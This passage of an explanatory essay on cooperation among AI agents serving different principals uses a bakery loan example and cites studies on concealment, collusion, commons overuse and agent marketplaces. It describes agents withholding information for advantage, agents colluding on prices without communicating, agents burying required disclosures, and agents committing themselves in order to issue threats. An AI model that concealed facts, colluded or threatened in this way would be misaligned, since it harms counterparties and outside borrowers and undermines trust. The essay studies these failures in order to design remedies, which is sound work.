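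Checking every part also did not establish that the whole proof was correct. The platform checked each theorem separately, so it could mark two theorems as "proved" even if each depended on the other. The team therefore rebuilt the entire tree outside the platform and checked it for circular dependencies before accepting the result. In the classification project, Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published one. Lean can reject a faulty argument, but mathematicians and agents had to find the repairs, one of which produced a new theorem.

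### Loan review without a proof checker

No program can confirm that the bakery will repay, so agents reviewing the application may disagree with no way to settle the matter. An orchestrator that checks their work is another model and may share their biases.

Parts of the job have something close to a proof checker. A program can recalculate the repayment ratio, confirm that last year's tax return is in the file and check that every figure in a summary appears in the document it cites. The bank can safely divide such tasks among as many agents as it likes. It can also adopt the practice of setting out exact statements before work starts, by asking for "annual rent, with the date of the next review" instead of "a summary of the accounts".

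A theorem stays true whatever other agents discover, so a mathematician who uses A to prove T never needs to read the proof of A. But the meaning of a financial fact can change. The risk agent needs to know the details behind "1.4 times", because the news about the lease makes some of them important and leaves others irrelevant. Nobody can write an interface that lists in advance every detail that might become important.

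The bank might do better to let one agent make the whole assessment, since forty pages of statements, a tax return and a few web pages fit easily in a modern model's context. A separate research agent would still improve security by keeping hostile web pages away from the customer files. Another agent could review the original documents before reading the assessing agent's conclusion, and ordinary programs could do the arithmetic. The bank would then use two or three agents, separated for reasons other than speed.

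If the bank needs speed, it can divide the work much more easily by loan application. A thousand applications are almost independent, so a thousand small teams can review them at the same time without exchanging messages. To choose the size of each team, the bank could test one agent and several agents on past applications, with the same documents, tools and total number of tokens. It should compare the cost of their mistakes as well as their average accuracy, because a team that wrongly refers ten sound businesses to a loan officer may still be worth using if it stops one bad loan.

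## Cooperation between agents that serve different people

All four agents in the loan team work for the bank, so if one of them leaves out the news about the lease, it does so by mistake. An agent that works for the bakery's owner might leave it out on purpose. If the bank asks what the bakery pays in rent, this agent can truthfully answer "$24,000 a year" without mentioning that the rent may soon rise by 40%. The bank's agent may also conceal that the bank would accept 7% interest after quoting 9%. Even though the two agents understand each other, each gets a better deal for its principal by withholding information. Businesses have already begun using agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026).

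### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail. One is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. For example, two of the bank's agents might each assume that the other has asked for the missing tax return. To demonstrate this kind of failure, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules require drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

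Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Suppose the bakery would pay up to 8% and the bank would accept 7%, but both agents bluff until the talks collapse. This counts as conflict even if the agents stay polite.

Collusion is cooperation that harms others, such as three banks' agents all refusing to lend below 9%. Agents can collude without exchanging messages, since each may learn that the others cut their rates when it does. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

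### Why both agents conceal

Suppose the bakery's agent can disclose or conceal the news about the lease, and the bank's agent can disclose or conceal the lowest rate it would accept. The table shows each side's hypothetical gain from the deal, with the bakery's first.

| | Bank's agent discloses | Bank's agent conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery's agent discloses | $2,000, $2,000 | $0, $3,000 |
| Bakery's agent conceals | $3,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

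If both agents disclose, they can agree on a smaller loan that the bakery can repay even after the rent rises. If only one discloses, the other uses the information to take all the gain. If both conceal, the bank charges a high rate to protect itself, and the loan is worth less to both sides.

The bakery's agent gains $1,000 more by concealing, whatever the bank's agent does. The same is true for the bank's agent, so both conceal and gain $1,000 each, although they would have gained $2,000 each if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

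Repeated deals can change the result. Suppose that after each deal there is a probability δ of another, and that each agent discloses until the other conceals something, then conceals in every later deal. In thousands of dollars, continued honesty is worth 2/(1 − δ) on average, while concealing now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is worth at least as much as concealing when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.8, honesty is worth $10,000 and concealing $7,000, while at δ = 0.2, honesty is worth $2,500 and concealing $3,250.

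This assumes that each agent always finds out when the other has concealed something. If it finds out with probability q, δ must be at least 1/(1 + q). If only a quarter of concealments are discovered, the agents need at least an 80% chance of dealing again, which may not be the case for a bakery that borrows once a decade.

Penalties and contracts can work even for a single deal. The next table shows the bakery's gain if a regulator fines either side $1,500 for concealment, or if a contract makes the side that conceals pay the other $1,500.

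| Bakery's agent | Bank's agent | No rule | Fine | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses | Discloses | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Conceals | Discloses | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Discloses | Conceals | $0 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Conceals | Conceals | $1,000 | −$500 | $1,000 |

Under either rule, the bakery's agent does better by disclosing, whatever the bank's agent does. The contract also compensates an honest side when the other side is dishonest. But if only a quarter of concealments are detected, the fine or payment has to exceed $4,000 to outweigh the $1,000 gain from concealing.

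### Four remedies tested on language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games of this kind, including one with the same payoffs in points. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

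| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models were following their instructions, so the score of 0.07 doesn't show that they are selfish by nature. The last column is encouraging because competition between models strengthened cooperation when there was a remedy, although it eroded cooperation when there wasn't. However, the software reported every move truthfully and enforced every contract, whereas much of the difficulty in a real loan is finding out what the other side concealed.

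Reputation works only if records are accurate, agents can't escape them by taking a new identity, and others treat honest agents better. The models did not meet the last condition, because they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In theory, the records of a partner's past partners help show whether the partner cheated or punished a cheat, but giving the models these records made cooperation slightly worse.

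Reputation gives sellers little reason to treat customers well if customers never leave. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which sellers knew more than buyers. In some conditions, buyer agents kept going to sellers even though the buyers would have earned more on average by staying out of the market.

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that hands over its decision. In the loan example, it could promise to disclose for both sides if both use it, and to conceal for the side that uses it if the other doesn't. If the bank uses this mediator, the bakery gets $2,000 by using it too and at most $1,000 by staying out. If the bank stays out, using the mediator is at least as good for the bakery as acting alone. Both sides must trust the mediator to keep its promise and protect their secrets, which would be hard if the bank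 owned it. The agents also have to recognise that using it is in their interest. GPT-4o often failed to recognise this and scored 0.24, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.86.

Contracts produced the highest total, but they did not always divide it evenly. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Contracts also require proof of a breach, a court or other body to enforce them, and a debtor that can pay. Hammond and colleagues add that the law on agents' contractual obligations is underdeveloped, and that an agent able to bind itself could use this power to make threats. For example, it could commit to walking away unless it gets nearly all the gain.

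Letting agents punish one another may not help either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents decided over ten rounds how much to contribute to a common fund. Allowing players to penalise others raises final contributions by about 12 tokens in experiments with people, but it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens with language models. Some agents immediately penalised the most conspicuous contributor. A fine set by a regulator would avoid this problem because the agents would not choose whom to punish.

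Disclosure rules require agents to reveal particular facts, such as the date of the next rent review. They depend on the rule's author knowing which facts will matter and on someone being able to check the answers. An agent could also comply by burying the date in a 200-page attachment. The bank is safer getting the lease from the landlord where it can. Disclosure can also help agents collude. If every bank has to publish its rates each hour, each bank's agent will quickly see when another bank cuts its rate.

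### Sharing a limited resource

Cooperation can be harder when many agents use the same resource, because each bears only part of the harm from its own overuse. Loan officers' time is one example. If every applicant's agent applies to thirty banks and chooses later, officers will spend most of their time on loans that nobody takes up.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. The group can therefore take 50 tons every month, or 10 tons per agent, but the fish die out if fewer than 5 tons remain.

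The researchers tested 15 models on the lake problem and two similar ones, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 53.3% of runs, and most models exhausted it within two months on average. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had already played together, the survival rate fell to 33.3%, though with only 15 runs this is a drop from eight successes to five.

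Results improved when agents were asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. However, the prompt, as quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also included the largest catch the lake could sustain. The improvement may therefore come as much from not having to calculate this limit as from moral reasoning.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents running on eight newer models wrote rules as short programs and voted on each one, and software enforced those that passed. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without any agent starving rose from 52.5% without rules to 75.0% with them, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, the share was zero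 without rules and 2.5% with them. A starting reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%, mostly because agents divided the reserve among themselves.

In the scarce lake, agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it. Rehm tested how the ballot's wording affected their votes. The same law passed 8% of the time when the ballot's preview named the agent it would expel, and 55% when the expulsion came later and the preview omitted it. A gap remained even when voters saw the full program, although most of them described the expulsion in their own words. Enforcing rules is therefore not enough if agents judge them by their presentation. A bakery's agent might likewise reject an immediate fee but accept a clause that imposes the same fee in the second year.

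In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve but could not talk or make rules. Each had to maintain its own electricity supply, and could also store energy privately or reduce its consumption. All three models tested preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the maximum rate of replenishment. When demand was 20% higher, their early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest.

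The researchers calculated that four purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to their own future supply, so the agents served both the group and their own principals badly. The models were mostly small, and allowing them to communicate might have changed the result.

### A simulated market that rewards speed

In a market, agents also have to find each other. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated one at Microsoft with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. It had to find everything the customer wanted at the lowest price:

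customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price. If a meal usually costs $20, a customer who buys it for $18 gains $22, but loses $18 if the restaurant lacks the required parking.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers when the market showed them the three best matches. They did worse with an ordinary search. Customers' total gain also fell when the list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

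Every model also showed a strong bias toward the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Taking the first proposal does no harm if all the proposals are equally good. But if the bakery's agent behaves this way, a bank that offers 9% after one second will beat a bank that offers 7% after a minute, and banks will compete on speed instead of price. The market could prevent this by holding all proposals until a deadline, as long as the agent then compares them properly.

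Some businesses in the simulation made false claims, such as having won restaurant awards. These claims increased payments to those businesses from several of the weaker models but barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may choose better.

### Trials with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on real trades. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose trades the employees actually carried out.

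Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

People did not notice when they had the weaker agent. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A bakery's owner would have even more trouble noticing a bad deal, because few owners see what other borrowers pay.

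*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes between agents that create value, transfer it to the other side or destroy it, for instance through delay. Opus's better prices were transfers, because every dollar a seller gained came from a buyer. But people represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each, which may have created value. The traders were colleagues exchanging cheap items, so the trial provides little evidence about how agents behave when one side has a strong reason to deceive the other.

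In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each talked briefly with Claude about their reading, then sent an agent to trade a book for them. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. Similarly, the bakery's agent could win a lower interest rate when the owner would have preferred smaller repayments in winter.

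### Is it enough for each agent to be loyal?

Much AI safety research aims to align an agent with its principal, so that it reliably pursues what that principal wants. Hammond and colleagues argue that this cannot prevent conflict when principals want different things. In the payoff example, both agents are perfectly loyal and neither makes a mistake, yet each principal gains $1,000 less than it could have. More capable agents would make the same choice and could cause harm faster and on a larger scale, for example by applying to every bank in the country within minutes.

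The best reply is that a loyal agent can try to change the rules. Both principals would be better off with a contract that punishes concealment, so an agent that serves its principal well should propose one. People with opposed interests have long relied on contracts and courts, and agents may be better at using them. Hammond and colleagues themselves note that AI could search through more possible agreements, monitor compliance, and mediate. In *CoopEval*, models instructed to pursue only their own points wrote contracts and voted for them, which supports this reply.

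This reply works well for the bakery and the bank, as long as someone can detect concealment, but badly for people outside the deal. Three banks could also gain from agreeing never to lend below 9%, and their loyal agents would have the same reason to propose it. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support such collusion. Borrowers therefore need to be protected by rules that the banks' agents cannot rewrite, such as competition law.

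Another option is to limit what an agent may do for its principal, as professional rules do for lawyers. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* ("AI agents negotiate in your place"), reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. A rule for loan negotiations might let agents keep secrets but forbid them to lie. The bakery's agent could still answer "$24,000 a year" and stop there. But if the bank's agent asked whether the rent was likely to rise, the bakery's agent would have to tell the truth or refuse to answer, and a refusal would give the bank good reason to look at the lease.
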